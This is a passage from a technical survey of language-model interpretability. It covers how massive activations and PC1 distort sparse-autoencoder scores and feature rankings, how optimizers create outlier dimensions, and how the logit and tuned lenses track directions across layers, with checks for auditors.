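| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 892 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.67% | 20.8% | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

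Of the nine SAEs, the Qwen SAE ranks first on the usual score and the Gemma-2-9B SAE ranks last. Outside PC1, the Qwen SAE ranks last and the Gemma-2-9B SAE does better than four others.

These SAEs still capture a lot of structure outside PC1. In GPT-2, the SAE leaves 14% of the variance there unexplained, while keeping the 64 largest principal components at each token leaves 36%. But the corrected score weights directions by their variance, so an SAE can score well and still miss a concept that moves the stream only a little.

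Gao and colleagues saw a sign of this problem in GPT-2 small in 2024. They scaled every stream to length one before training, which stops a massive token from outweighing the others. But the massive values still outweigh everything else within that token. In the worked example, they make up 99.7% of its squared length, so an SAE could reproduce only those two values and have an error of 0.3%. Gao and colleagues found that streams at the first position were by far the easiest to reconstruct, yet substituting the reconstructions into the model made predictions worse there than at other positions. They suggested that the last layer cancels the massive values. If so, the model has to predict the next token from the part of the stream that the SAE reproduced poorly.

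### Important features that do not recur

SAEs trained with different random seeds learn different features even without massive activations. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 features on a feed-forward block in Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed. The runs shared only 30% of their features.

Delisle and Tan found the opposite. They counted a feature as shared if its cosine similarity with some feature in the other SAE was at least 0.7, and measured its importance by how much the model's loss rose when they set its coefficient to zero. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run. For 50 features picked at random, the figure would be about 27. Across models, the larger PC1's share was, the less reproducible the top 50 were (correlation −0.93). This pattern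 holds only at the very top of the ranking. Among the top 300 features in GPT-2, 60% recurred, a higher proportion than in the whole dictionary.

### How features tile PC1

Suppose PC1 points along the unit vector $v$, the stream at a massive token is $1000\,v$, and $u$ is some perpendicular unit vector. One feature along $v$ with a coefficient of 1,000 rebuilds the stream exactly. So do two features at 60 degrees to $v$:

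$$d_1 = 0.5\,v + 0.866\,u, \qquad d_2 = 0.5\,v - 0.866\,u, \qquad 1000\,d_1 + 1000\,d_2 = 1000\,v .$$

The parts along $u$ cancel. Both solutions have zero error and use far fewer than 64 features, so the TopK objective does not favour either. The choice of $u$ is also arbitrary. If a second run uses another perpendicular direction, its features have a cosine similarity of 0.25 with $d_1$ and $d_2$, and none of them count as shared.

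Removing $d_2$ leaves $500\,v + 866\,u$, so the reconstruction has an error of 866 along $u$, where ordinary streams have a component of about 1. Later blocks receive a large vector that the model never produces, and the loss jumps. The ranking therefore lists both features as important, although neither has a meaning apart from the other. Removing both causes no error along $u$, and the model loses only PC1.

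Delisle and Tan call such features tiles. Each dictionary had 38 to 106 tiles, about 1% of its active features, and at most 2.6% of the tiles recurred in another run. Features closely aligned with PC1 recurred every time, but five of the ten dictionaries had none. At GPT-2's massive tokens, about 63 of the 64 active features were at least slightly aligned with PC1.

To test for cancellation, they added up the squared lengths of these features' perpendicular parts and divided by the squared length of their sum. Unrelated vectors give a ratio of about 1, and cancellation raises it. Random groups of features gave 0.89 to 0.99, while the PC1-aligned ones gave 1.9 in Gemma-2-9B to 457 in Qwen. In another test, they removed only the perpendicular part of each top-50 feature in GPT-2, which left PC1 intact, and 97% of the damage remained. That fits the explanation but is weaker evidence, because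 an ordinary feature has almost nothing along PC1. The Gemma models, which have little tiling, gave similar figures.

Removing the whole group should raise the loss mainly by removing PC1, and in Qwen it did. The loss rose by 7.7 when Delisle and Tan removed the entire group, by 6.1 when they removed only its PC1 part, and by 0.7 when they removed only the rest. The result was less clear in GPT-2, where the group was much larger and probably included many ordinary features.

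They also proved that infinitely many TopK SAEs can perfectly reconstruct PC1 in isolation. A real SAE must also reconstruct the rest of the activation, which seems to limit which of these solutions it can use. When they retrained only the PC1-aligned group from 40 random starts, none of the new groups came within 1% of the original's error. So the tiles from one run can't be replaced by just any set that adds up to PC1.

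### Penalizing large coefficients

In the sketch, the two tiles need coefficients that total 2,000, while a single aligned feature needs 1,000. A penalty on the size of the coefficients should therefore discourage tiling. Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to their GPT-2 SAEs, and the share of the top 50 that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. The number of active features and the reconstruction error changed by less than 1%.

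The penalty made different runs learn similar partly aligned features, rather than concentrating PC1 in one feature as in the sketch. Partly aligned features still made up 73% of the top 50, and the number per dictionary grew from 65 to about 1,300. The result also depends on the training setup. In a separate set of GPT-2 runs that limited the size of each training step's gradient, a penalty of the same strength left only 53 features active, and the SAE reproduced nothing outside PC1.

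Older SAEs, which use ReLU and an ordinary sparsity penalty, barely have the problem. Between 95% and 100% of their top 50 features recurred in all eight models tested. Paulo and Belrose had also found them more stable than TopK SAEs. But Gao and colleagues dropped the sparsity penalty because it shrinks every coefficient towards zero, and their TopK SAEs reconstructed the residual stream more accurately with the same number of active features.

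Delisle and Tan also tried starting the SAE with one feature along PC1. The typical number of tiles in GPT-2 fell from 65 to one, and 68% of the top 50 recurred. However, the unexplained variance outside PC1 rose from 14.9% to 16.5%.

### Taking PC1 out of the dictionary

Their main repair, PC1 bypass, removes PC1 before the SAE sees the stream and restores it afterwards. With $\mu$ as the average stream and $v_1$ as the unit vector along PC1,

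$$c = v_1\cdot(x-\mu), \qquad \hat{x} = \mu + \mathrm{SAE}(x-\mu-c\,v_1) + c\,v_1 .$$

The model still receives the signal its attention sinks need, and the SAE can use all its features for the rest. A simpler repair is to keep the existing SAE and exclude from the ranking any feature whose squared cosine with PC1 is 0.01 or more, which removes 0.7% to 3.9% of the features.

| Model | Whole dictionary, standard | Whole dictionary, bypass | Top 50, standard | Top 50, aligned features excluded | Top 50, bypass |
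|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46.6% | 44.3% | 5.5% | 77.5% | 73.0% |
| Pythia-70M | 47.0% | 45.5% | 47.5% | 81.5% | 81.0% |
| Pythia-160M | 49.0% | 46.5% | 13.0% | 87.0% | 83.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 62.9% | 58.7% | 6.0% | 90.0% | 92.0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 62.4% | 61.1% | 4.0% | 96.0% | 95.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.2% | 68.0% | 39.5% | 90.5% | 94.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.8% | 61.4% | 6.0% | 95.0% | 99.5% |
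| Gemma-2-2B | 58.1% | 62.1% | 87.0% | 96.0% | 93.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.1% | 60.6% | 92.0% | 92.0% | 94.5% |

In the tenth model, Llama-3.1-70B, the bypass raised the share of the top 50 features that recur in another run from 38% to 84%.

Excluding features works about as well as retraining for getting a stable ranking. Only bypass improves the reconstruction, and the improvement is large only in Qwen, where the error outside PC1 fell by 34%. In the other models, it fell by 0.8% to 4.9%. Substituting the reconstruction into Qwen raised the loss by 0.065 with bypass and 0.115 without it.

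The repair hardly made the dictionary as a whole more stable. Afterward, between 44% and 68% of all features recurred, slightly fewer than before in GPT-2 and the Pythia models. PC1 explains why the top of the ranking is so unstable, but most of the disagreement between runs must have another cause. Gerasimov and colleagues, as summarized by Delisle and Tan, found that the subspaces spanned by groups of features recur much more reliably than individual features. That would fit Paulo and Belrose's view of an SAE as one useful way to divide up the stream rather than a list of the model's true features.

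### Whether the new rankings find better features

A stable ranking could still consist of useless features, so Delisle and Tan tested whether the top 50 could steer a model to switch between "is" and "are". From each top 50, they chose the five best features and copied their coefficients from a sentence whose subject had the opposite grammatical number. An edit counted as a success only if the verb switched and copying from a sentence with a different non-subject noun left the verb unchanged.

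Edits based on the original rankings never succeeded in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. Excluding PC1-aligned features raised the success rates to 9%, 32% and 4%, and bypass raised them to 7%, 38% and 2%. When the edits were twice as large, the rates with exclusion rose to 49%, 73% and 47%, while those for the original rankings stayed at or near zero. In Gemma-2-2B every method succeeded about 64% of the time, and in Pythia-160M no method ever succeeded. On a second task, swapping the name in sentences of the "Mary and John" type, the repairs helped noticeably only in GPT-2, where success rose from 0.4% to about 12%.

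One language model described each top feature, and another used the description to predict where the feature would be active. With bypass, the AUC of these predictions rose from 0.55 to 0.73 in Pythia-1.4B but fell from 0.84 to 0.74 in Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's tiles are probably easy to describe because they are active almost only at the start-of-text token, so a high score doesn't mean such a feature is worth studying.

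Linear probes on the stream do not have this problem. Removing PC1 changed their average accuracy on four text classification tasks by less than 0.2 percentage points in every model.

### Crosscoders and released dictionaries

A crosscoder is an SAE that learns one dictionary for two sets of activations, such as those from two stages of a model's training. Auditors could use one to look for features that training has added. Delisle and Tan trained crosscoders on pairs of layers and checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, and only 3% to 4% of the top 50 features recurred in another run. When they bypassed PC1 in both inputs, 83% to 93% recurred. Bypassing a random direction did not improve recurrence.

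They then tested SAEs released by other groups. In Gemma Scope 2, a collection for Gemma 3 models, the error outside PC1 was typically 2.1 times the overall error. One middle-layer SAE for Gemma 3 1B left 12% of all variance unexplained but 27% of the variance outside PC1. For the original Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, the typical ratios were 1.02 to 1.05, partly because of how their developers prepare the data. OpenAI's SAEs centre and rescale each stream, for instance, and the ratio for the same GPT-2 SAE is 10.9 before rescaling and 1.03 after it.

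Qwen Scope, a collection of SAEs for Qwen models, shows how an SAE can fail on tokens it never saw in training. Its developers left streams with extreme norms out of the training data. The ratio in early and middle layers is about 1.03 without those tokens, which make up about 0.8% of the data, and between 92 and 220 with them. When they are included, the layer 18 SAE with 50 active features still appears to explain 77% of the variance, but its error outside PC1 is 21 times the variance there, far worse than if it always output the average stream.

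### Dense features

Many SAEs also contain dense features, which are active on more than 10% of tokens. They look suspicious because SAE features are supposed to activate rarely. Gao and colleagues noticed that some came in pairs pointing in opposite directions, including a feature for the first token, and suspected that training had failed to find a better solution.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this on Gemma 2 2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They removed the subspace spanned by the dense features from the stream and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had far fewer dense features than the original. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary features did not have this effect, so dense features reflect something in the stream. The pairs arise because SAE coefficients cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two opposite features to represent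 both sides of a line.

Some of the dense features had recognizable functions, such as tracking position in a sentence or paragraph, or making next tokens that start with a particular letter more likely. One pair regulated the model's confidence, and its effect shrank when the researchers froze the RMSNorm scale, as expected from the confidence neurons in GPT-2. Others seemed to follow whatever the current text was about. One pair distinguished facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. If an auditor labelled such a feature from a few examples, the label would be wrong in other texts. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense features.

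One pair of opposite features reconstructed most of PC1 and had no clear meaning. Gemma-2-2B is also the only model in which Delisle and Tan found two features closely aligned with PC1, so the two studies may have found the same kind of pair. In Gemma, then, an SAE tends to represent PC1 with stable, aligned features, while in GPT-2 or Qwen it breaks PC1 into tiles. The studies agree that PC1 is a real direction, but also that an SAE may divide it in ways the model doesn't. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues warn that dense features may span the right subspace without matching the model's own directions.

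### How far the findings carry

Using short passages exaggerates the problem, because the first token makes up at least 0.8% of the data when passages have at most 128 tokens. In the worked example, PC1's share would fall from 77% to 14% if one token in 2,000 were massive instead of one in 100. When Delisle and Tan tested a released SAE for Pythia-160M, PC1's share also fell, from 88% with 128-token passages to 33% with 2,049-token ones, and the dominance factor fell from 8.1 to 1.5. They did not repeat the comparison between seeds on long passages.

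Their dictionaries are also small, with 2,048 to 32,768 features, whereas Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million on GPT-4. Doubling the width of the GPT-2 dictionary did not change the typical number of tiles, which is some evidence that increasing size alone does not fix the problem. Layer depth matters more. At the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, PC1 held only 11% of the variance, and 96% of the top 50 features recurred without any repair.

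Gemma's apparent immunity depends on the ranking method. When Delisle and Tan ranked features by coefficient times gradient instead of by ablation, only 16% of Gemma-2-9B's top 50 recurred, and bypass raised this only to 47%. In GPT-2, part of the instability comes from setting coefficients to zero. Replacing each positive coefficient with another positive value of the same feature made 83% of the top 50 recur, without any repair. In Pythia-1.4B, the same replacement made only 28% recur.

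### Checks before trusting a score or a ranking

An auditor who receives a variance score should compute PC1's share of the variance, $w$, on the same tokens and divide the unexplained fraction by $1-w$. If an SAE explains 99% of the variance and PC1 holds 95% of it, the SAE misses about 20% of the rest. It also helps to recompute PC1's share without the first position and special tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B this lowered the share from 97% to 3%, so leaving those tokens out would be enough. In Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%, so the auditor would need bypass or a filter on the norm. Any filter or rescaling should match the one used in training the SAE.

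Before interpreting a highly ranked feature, the auditor should compute its squared cosine with PC1 and set the feature aside if the value is 0.01 or more. In a model with thousands of stream coordinates, a random direction almost never reaches that value. In GPT-2, which has 768 coordinates, about 0.6% of random directions do, so the rule will also discard a few features unrelated to PC1.

The auditor should then train a second SAE with a different seed, check whether the feature reappears, and repeat the ranking with a different measure of importance. Recurrence alone doesn't validate a feature, because the coefficient penalty produced partly aligned features that recurred in most runs. If the feature is supposed to represent deception, changing its coefficient should also change deceptive behaviour, while a matched control edit should not.

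## Whether single coordinates have special meaning

The massive values behind PC1 lie in a few coordinates of the residual stream, and many models also have coordinates that are unusually large at nearly every token. Nothing obvious in the architecture explains either pattern. A large component could point in any direction, and in almost any direction it would be spread thinly over thousands of coordinates. A model has a privileged basis if its coordinate axes behave differently from randomly chosen directions.

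### The rotation argument

Take a rotation matrix $R$, for which $R^\top R = I$, and replace the stream $x$ with $\tilde{x} = Rx$ at every depth. To compensate, multiply the embeddings and every writing matrix by $R$, and every reading matrix by $R^\top$:

$$\tilde{W}_{\text{write}} = R\,W_{\text{write}}, \qquad \tilde{W}_{\text{read}} = W_{\text{read}}R^\top, \qquad \tilde{W}_{\text{read}}\,\tilde{x} = W_{\text{read}}R^\top R\,x = W_{\text{read}}\,x .$$

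Every block receives the same input as before, so the model computes the same function with different coordinates. If only matrices acted on the stream, any invertible matrix could replace $R$. But normalization divides by the norm, which rotations preserve and most other matrices do not.

A rotation can also disturb two other steps in LayerNorm, mean subtraction and multiplication by learned gains. Mean subtraction singles out the all-ones direction but treats all coordinates alike, so it cannot explain why a few of them stand out. An analyst can fold both steps into the neighbouring weights, and the rotation argument then holds exactly for the finished model. During training, however, each coordinate has its own gain parameter, so training may still favour some axes.

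### Elhage, Lasenby and Olah's experiments

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 stream coordinates. They counted the coordinates whose absolute value ever exceeded 6 in a batch of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens. A typical layer had 20 to 60 such coordinates. This count depends on the threshold and includes coordinates that exceeded it at only one token.

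They therefore added a test without a threshold, the kurtosis of a single token's stream:

$$\kappa = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^4}{\Big(\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2\Big)^2} .$$

The coordinates of a random direction in a high-dimensional space look like independent draws from a normal distribution, apart from their overall scale. If every feature points in a random direction, the residual stream is a weighted sum of such vectors, so its coordinates are also normally distributed and have a kurtosis of 3. A few very large coordinates raise the kurtosis, so a value above 3 indicates a privileged basis. A value of 3 does not rule one out, because each coordinate could hold its own normally distributed feature.

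The kurtosis of the model's residual stream was far above 3. It fell to almost exactly 3 when Elhage, Lasenby and Olah applied a random rotation to the recorded streams, so the test worked as intended. They then examined possible causes of the high kurtosis.

A model trained with RMSNorm in place of LayerNorm, using one gain for all coordinates, performed as well as the original, and its kurtosis was if anything higher. Outliers can therefore arise without LayerNorm's mean subtraction or its separate gain for each coordinate.

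Rounding was another possible cause, since a model might lose less precision by keeping large values in their own coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah rotated the trained model's weights as in the argument above. The loss was about 3.02 before the rotation and changed much less than it does between random seeds, which rules out rounding in the forward pass.

Rounding might still matter for the gradients during training. To test this, the researchers trained two models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the blocks. In one, all blocks shared the same rotation, so they computed in a different basis from the one in which the stream was stored. The stored stream had a kurtosis of about 3, but in the blocks' basis the values were as heavy-tailed as in the ordinary model. This is strong evidence against rounding as the cause of the outliers, because they follow the axes of the weight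 matrices rather than the axes in which the stream is summed.

In the other model, every read and write had its own rotation. The stream's kurtosis was again about 3, and only slight outliers appeared in the blocks' bases, mostly in early layers. Large outliers therefore seem to occur only when many blocks share the same axes. Both rotated models trained about as well as the baseline, so transformers do not need a privileged basis to train well. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah suspected, by elimination, that the Adam optimizer causes the privileged basis, but they did not test this directly.

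### The case against Adam

Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, scales the update of each weight separately:

$$\Delta\theta_i = -\eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i}+\epsilon} ,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $m_i$ is a running average of the weight's gradient and $v_i$ a running average of its square. Suppose two weights have the gradient (3, 4). On its first step, Adam changes both by the same amount, so it moves along (1, 1). Now rotate the axes so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0). Adam moves along (1, 0), which is (0.6, 0.8) in the old coordinates. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which simply follows the gradient, takes the same step in both cases.

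*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) proves that Adam depends on the axes in this way, while SGD and two newer optimizers, Muon and Shampoo, do not. In one experiment, Singh trained pairs of small transformers to add numbers modulo 47. In each pair, the models initially computed the same function, but one had its queries and keys rotated within each head. For comparison, Singh also trained models that differed only by a perturbation of $10^{-7}$. With Adam, the rotated pair's outputs diverged at the first step, by about 10,000 times as much as the perturbed pair's. By the end of training, the products of the rotated pair's query and key matrices differed by 56%. With SGD, the rotated pair stayed as close as the perturbed pair.

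Singh rotated the inside of attention heads rather than the residual stream, though Adam squares each weight's gradient separately in both places. The proof shows that Adam can favour particular axes, but not why it makes a few coordinates so large.

Training the same model with different optimizers gives more direct evidence. In an experiment with a 12-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with SGD. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

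Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *From Attention to Activation*, ran a larger comparison on GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters. They also designed OrthoAdam, which rotates each gradient with a fixed random matrix, applies Adam in the rotated basis and rotates the update back. In most versions they added 1 to the softmax denominator so that attention heads could attend to nothing.

| Optimizer | Normalization gain | Softmax | Mean kurtosis | Perplexity |
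|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | one per coordinate | modified | 230 | 26.6 |
| Adam | single | modified | 140 | 26.6 |
| SGD with momentum, 8 times as long | single | modified | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum, 8 times as long | single | modified | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | single | modified | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | one per coordinate | modified | 381 | 26.7 |
| OrthoAdam | single | ordinary | 323 | 27.3 |

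Changing only the optimizer, from Adam to OrthoAdam, lowers the kurtosis from 140 to 3 with almost no increase in perplexity. But the optimizer is not the only cause, because outliers return when the model uses separate gains or an ordinary softmax (last two rows).

The ordinary softmax mostly affects the first token. In GPT-2 models of the same size that trained for longer, modifying only the softmax lowered the first token's kurtosis from 515 to 175 and left the other tokens at about 140. Using only OrthoAdam lowered the other tokens' kurtosis from 142 to 20 but the first token's only to 446. Kaul and colleagues conclude that attention sinks and the outliers at every token are unrelated. Their Llama-style model does not fully fit this conclusion, because OrthoAdam alone left the other tokens' kurtosis at 170, while the two changes together lowered it to 7.

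He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, also attribute outliers to a combination of causes. Outliers appeared with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, even when the normalization had no gains. Raising $\epsilon$, which weakens Adam's separate scaling of each weight, usually reduced them. Their version of kurtosis is 1 when all coordinates are equally large. In a model with 125 million parameters, replacing AdamW with SOAP, which runs AdamW in rotated coordinates, lowered average kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1. Keeping AdamW but removing the normalization layers lowered it to 12.0, and making both changes lowered it to 1.2.

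These results suggest that any part of training that treats coordinates separately can create a privileged basis. Adam does this without separate gains, which also do it when the optimizer lacks Adam's preferred axes.

### Models trained with Muon

Many recent open models are trained with the Muon optimizer, which takes the singular value decomposition of a weight matrix's averaged gradient, $G = U\Sigma V^\top$, and uses $UV^\top$ as the update. If we rotate the residual stream by $R$, the gradient of a matrix that writes to the stream becomes $RG$ and its update becomes $R\,UV^\top$. The update rotates with the stream, so no axis is special.

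Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Excess kurtosis was 1,819 with Adam and 361 when Muon was used for every weight matrix. It was 1,575 with the more common arrangement, which uses Muon for the hidden layers and Adam for the embeddings. The embedding matrix has one column per stream coordinate, so Adam can still favour particular coordinates there, and this preference carries through to the later layers.

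Park and colleagues then gave the normalization a single gain and added learned matrices, next to the embedding and unembedding, that can spread large values over many coordinates. With only one of these changes, excess kurtosis was 67 in one case and 703 in the other. With both, it was 0.04, and the benchmark average was almost the same as the Adam model's (41.4 against 41.5). Excess kurtosis stayed near zero when they trained on a trillion tokens, though the model still had attention sinks.

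According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the developers of Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 pretrained them with Muon, and the usual recipe keeps AdamW for embeddings, output matrices and scalar parameters. *Convergence of Practical Muon* (2026) splits the parameters the same way in its experiments and also uses AdamW for the normalization parameters. This setup resembles the one that hardly reduced the outliers in Park and colleagues' test. An auditor should therefore measure the kurtosis of a Muon-trained model rather than assume that its axes are ordinary.

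*Beyond Outliers* (Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2025) complicates the optimizer explanation. Vlassis and colleagues trained models with six optimizers and divided the largest value in the final stream by the median. Muon had the lowest ratio, as expected, but Shampoo had the highest, although in theory Shampoo, like Muon, does not depend on the axes. An earlier study by He and colleagues found that a method similar to Shampoo reduces outliers. That study took measurements throughout the stream, whereas Vlassis and colleagues measured only near the output, which may explain part of the conflict. Vlassis and colleagues also found that a higher learning rate raised the ratio with every optimizer.

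Changing the optimizer after pretraining has little effect on activation outliers. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) found only small differences in activation kurtosis between models fine-tuned with Adam and with Muon, which makes sense if most outliers form during pretraining.

### What outlier dimensions do

An outlier dimension is a coordinate that is large for most tokens, while massive activations are much larger values that occur at a few tokens. An outlier dimension can also have massive activations. In the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, Qiu and colleagues found that one of the two coordinates with massive activations at the first token is also consistently large for most other tokens.

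Studies do not always distinguish massive activations from outlier dimensions. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) reports a massive activation in an ordinary 290-million-parameter transformer. But the coordinate looks more like an outlier dimension, because it is only 1.01 times as large at the first token as it is on average, and the largest coordinate's average size is about 28 times the median.

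Qiu and colleagues think outlier dimensions and attention sinks both serve to rescale everything else. Each gain applies to one coordinate, so a model can pair a large value with a very small gain only along a coordinate axis. This may be why outliers returned under OrthoAdam when each coordinate had its own gain. When Qiu and colleagues added an explicit gate after the normalization in a model with gated attention, its largest activation fell from 2,800 to 430 and its loss fell slightly, from 1.957 to 1.951. Capping the values at 10 without such a gate raised the loss to 1.960.

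Near the output, outlier dimensions often have a more specific function. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, studied the vector that the output matrix multiplies in eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They called a coordinate an outlier dimension if its median size over 50,000 text fragments was among the top 1% of all values. Each model had 4 to 38 outlier dimensions among several thousand coordinates.

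Setting the 36 outlier dimensions of Pythia-12B to zero lowered its accuracy at predicting the next token from 43.0% to 34.3%, and raised the number of different tokens it predicted from 7,504 to 11,116. When only those 36 dimensions were kept, the model predicted just 195 different tokens, and its top prediction was "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 fragments. So the outlier dimensions push the model towards common words.

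The outlier dimensions favour common words in every context. When Pythia correctly predicted "States", its outlier dimensions added about 5 to the logit of "the", and the other 5,084 coordinates had to outweigh them. Five of the eight models followed this pattern. In two of the others, OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, removing the outlier dimensions lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. In the third, Stable-12B, removing them lowered accuracy a great deal, but they did not favour common words.

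Kaul and colleagues suspect that outlier dimensions are artefacts of the optimizer without meaningful content, which seems to conflict with these findings. Both can be partly right. Favouring common words is useful, but a model can do it along any direction, and the training procedure may only align that direction with a few axes. Pythia's training history fits this explanation. After 500 steps it already predicted common words too often, but it had only one outlier dimension. The number grew to 22 by step 3,000 and 38 by step 4,000, and removing them began to hurt accuracy noticeably only later. A coordinate's number has no meaning that carries over to another model.

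### Which methods depend on the axes

A privileged basis is compatible with linearity, because rotating the coordinates does not change whether a function is linear. The sum of the blocks' writes is also exact in any coordinates. Outlier dimensions can still distort several common measurements.

Suppose a stream has 1,000 coordinates. One is 50 at every token, and the others are random with a typical size of 1. The squared norm is about 2,500 + 999, so two unrelated tokens have a cosine similarity of about

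$$\frac{2500}{2500+999} \approx 0.71 .$$

Without the outlier, the similarity would be close to zero. With it, the kurtosis is about 510, and a rule that flags values above 10 picks out exactly one coordinate at every token. After a random rotation of the stream, the outlier contributes only about $50/\sqrt{1000} \approx 1.6$ to a typical coordinate. The kurtosis drops to about 3 and the rule flags almost nothing, but the cosine similarity is still 0.71.

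Magnitude thresholds therefore depend on the choice of axes, but cosine similarity does not. An outlier dimension distorts cosine similarity because it is large, and an equally large constant in any other direction would have the same effect. An auditor comparing the streams of two prompts should first subtract the average stream, which removes the constant and brings the similarity in this example back to about zero. If the outlier varies between tokens, subtracting the average won't fully remove it, so the auditor should also repeat the comparison without that coordinate.

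Methods that look for a few important coordinates are biased too. Suppose an auditor trains a probe for deception with a penalty on the sum of its absolute weights, so that it uses few coordinates. To contribute 1 to the probe's score, a coordinate that typically varies by 20 needs a weight of only 0.05, while one that varies by 1 needs a weight of 1. The penalty therefore favours outlier dimensions even if ordinary coordinates carry the same information. Scaling every coordinate to the same variance before training removes this advantage. An SAE's sparsity penalty does not have this bias because it applies to features, not stream coordinates. But researchers usually train SAEs with Adam, which may still make the learned features depend on the axes.

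In Qwen-14B, zeroing 38 outlier dimensions lowered accuracy from 49.9% to 32.2%, while zeroing the same number of random coordinates changed it by at most 0.1 percentage points. So random coordinates are too weak a control when an auditor ablates a supposed deception direction that overlaps with outlier dimensions. A better control is to remove a direction of similar average size that has no known connection to deception.

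An auditor can check whether a finding depends on the axes by applying a random rotation to the recorded streams and repeating the analysis. If the pattern disappears, it depends on the axes, but a pattern that remains may still reflect a large constant, as the cosine similarity of 0.71 does.

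## Whether a direction means the same thing at every layer

All layers share one vector space because they add to the same list of numbers, but the architecture doesn't force them to use the same direction for the same concept. A model may represent a concept along one direction at layer 10 and along another at layer 40. A random rotation of the recorded streams turns every layer in the same way, so if a concept's directions at two layers matched before the rotation, they still match afterwards.

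Because of the residual connection, a component keeps its direction through the final layer unless a block changes it. To move a concept to a different direction, a block has to cancel the old component and write a new one.

### A concept that turns by 90 degrees

Suppose the stream has two coordinates, and the output matrix scores "London" by the first and "Paris" by the second. An early block represents Paris as (2, 0). A later block then writes

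$$F(x) = (R - I)\,x, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

where $R$ is a rotation by 90 degrees. For the stream (2, 0), the write is (−2, 2), and the new stream is (0, 2). The model gives Paris a score of 2 and London a score of 0. But a researcher who applies the logit lens between the two blocks gets 2 for London and 0 for Paris. (Normalization would rescale both scores without changing their order.) The stream is still exactly the sum of its writes.

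The turn also affects other methods. A probe for Paris trained before the turn measures the first coordinate, so it reads 0 after the turn. Adding (1, 0) to the stream promotes Paris before the turn and London after it. Direct logit attribution assigns London 2 points from the early block and −2 from the later block, which cancel.

The logit lens would work here if the researcher multiplied the stream by $R$ first. In a real model, the researcher has to estimate such a matrix for each layer.

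Blocks also read the stream through different normalization gains. Srivastava and Kanan plotted the gains of LLaMA-2 7B's feed-forward blocks on a two-dimensional map, where they trace an arc of about 143 degrees from the first layer to the last. This angle is measured on the map rather than between the gain vectors, and only about 1% of the coordinates produce the turn. The gains are therefore unlikely to have much effect on a concept spread over thousands of coordinates, so large changes in a concept's direction must come mostly from what the blocks write.

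### From the logit lens to the tuned lens

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. It does not correct for changes in direction between layers. In 2023, Belrose and colleagues found that the lens was unreliable in early layers, favoured some tokens regardless of the input, and failed entirely on the BLOOM and OPT models, according to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026). They also found that the stream's covariance differed more between layers that were further apart.

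Their tuned lens trains a matrix $A_l$ and an offset $b_l$ for each layer so that

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_l x_l + b_l)\big)$$

matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. In the two-dimensional example, $A_l = R$ and $b_l = 0$ would match it exactly.

However, this training rewards anything that helps to predict the output, whether or not the later layers use it. A simpler, least-squares version shows why. Let $x$ be the stream at one position, let $c$ be everything else that later layers draw on, such as the streams of earlier tokens, and let $f(x, c)$ be the final stream. If $x$ and $c$ are jointly Gaussian, the best linear prediction of $f$ from $x$ has the slope

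$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right] + \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial c}\right]\Sigma_{cx}\,\Sigma_{xx}^{-1},$$

where $\Sigma_{cx}$ is the covariance of $c$ with $x$ and $\Sigma_{xx}$ is the covariance of $x$ with itself. The first term is the average effect of changing $x$. The second is there only because $x$ and $c$ vary together.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues applied several lenses to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as it answered a question. To reach the answer ("red"), the model first had to work out an intermediate concept ("Mars"). The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the model's depth onwards, and "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks. In roughly the first third of the model, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity, and the lens predicted better than the logit lens only because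 of its offset. The offset is the same for every input, so a tuned lens can predict the output fairly well in those layers without using the stream.

### The Jacobian lens

The J-lens keeps only the average effect of changing the stream. For layer $l$, its matrix is

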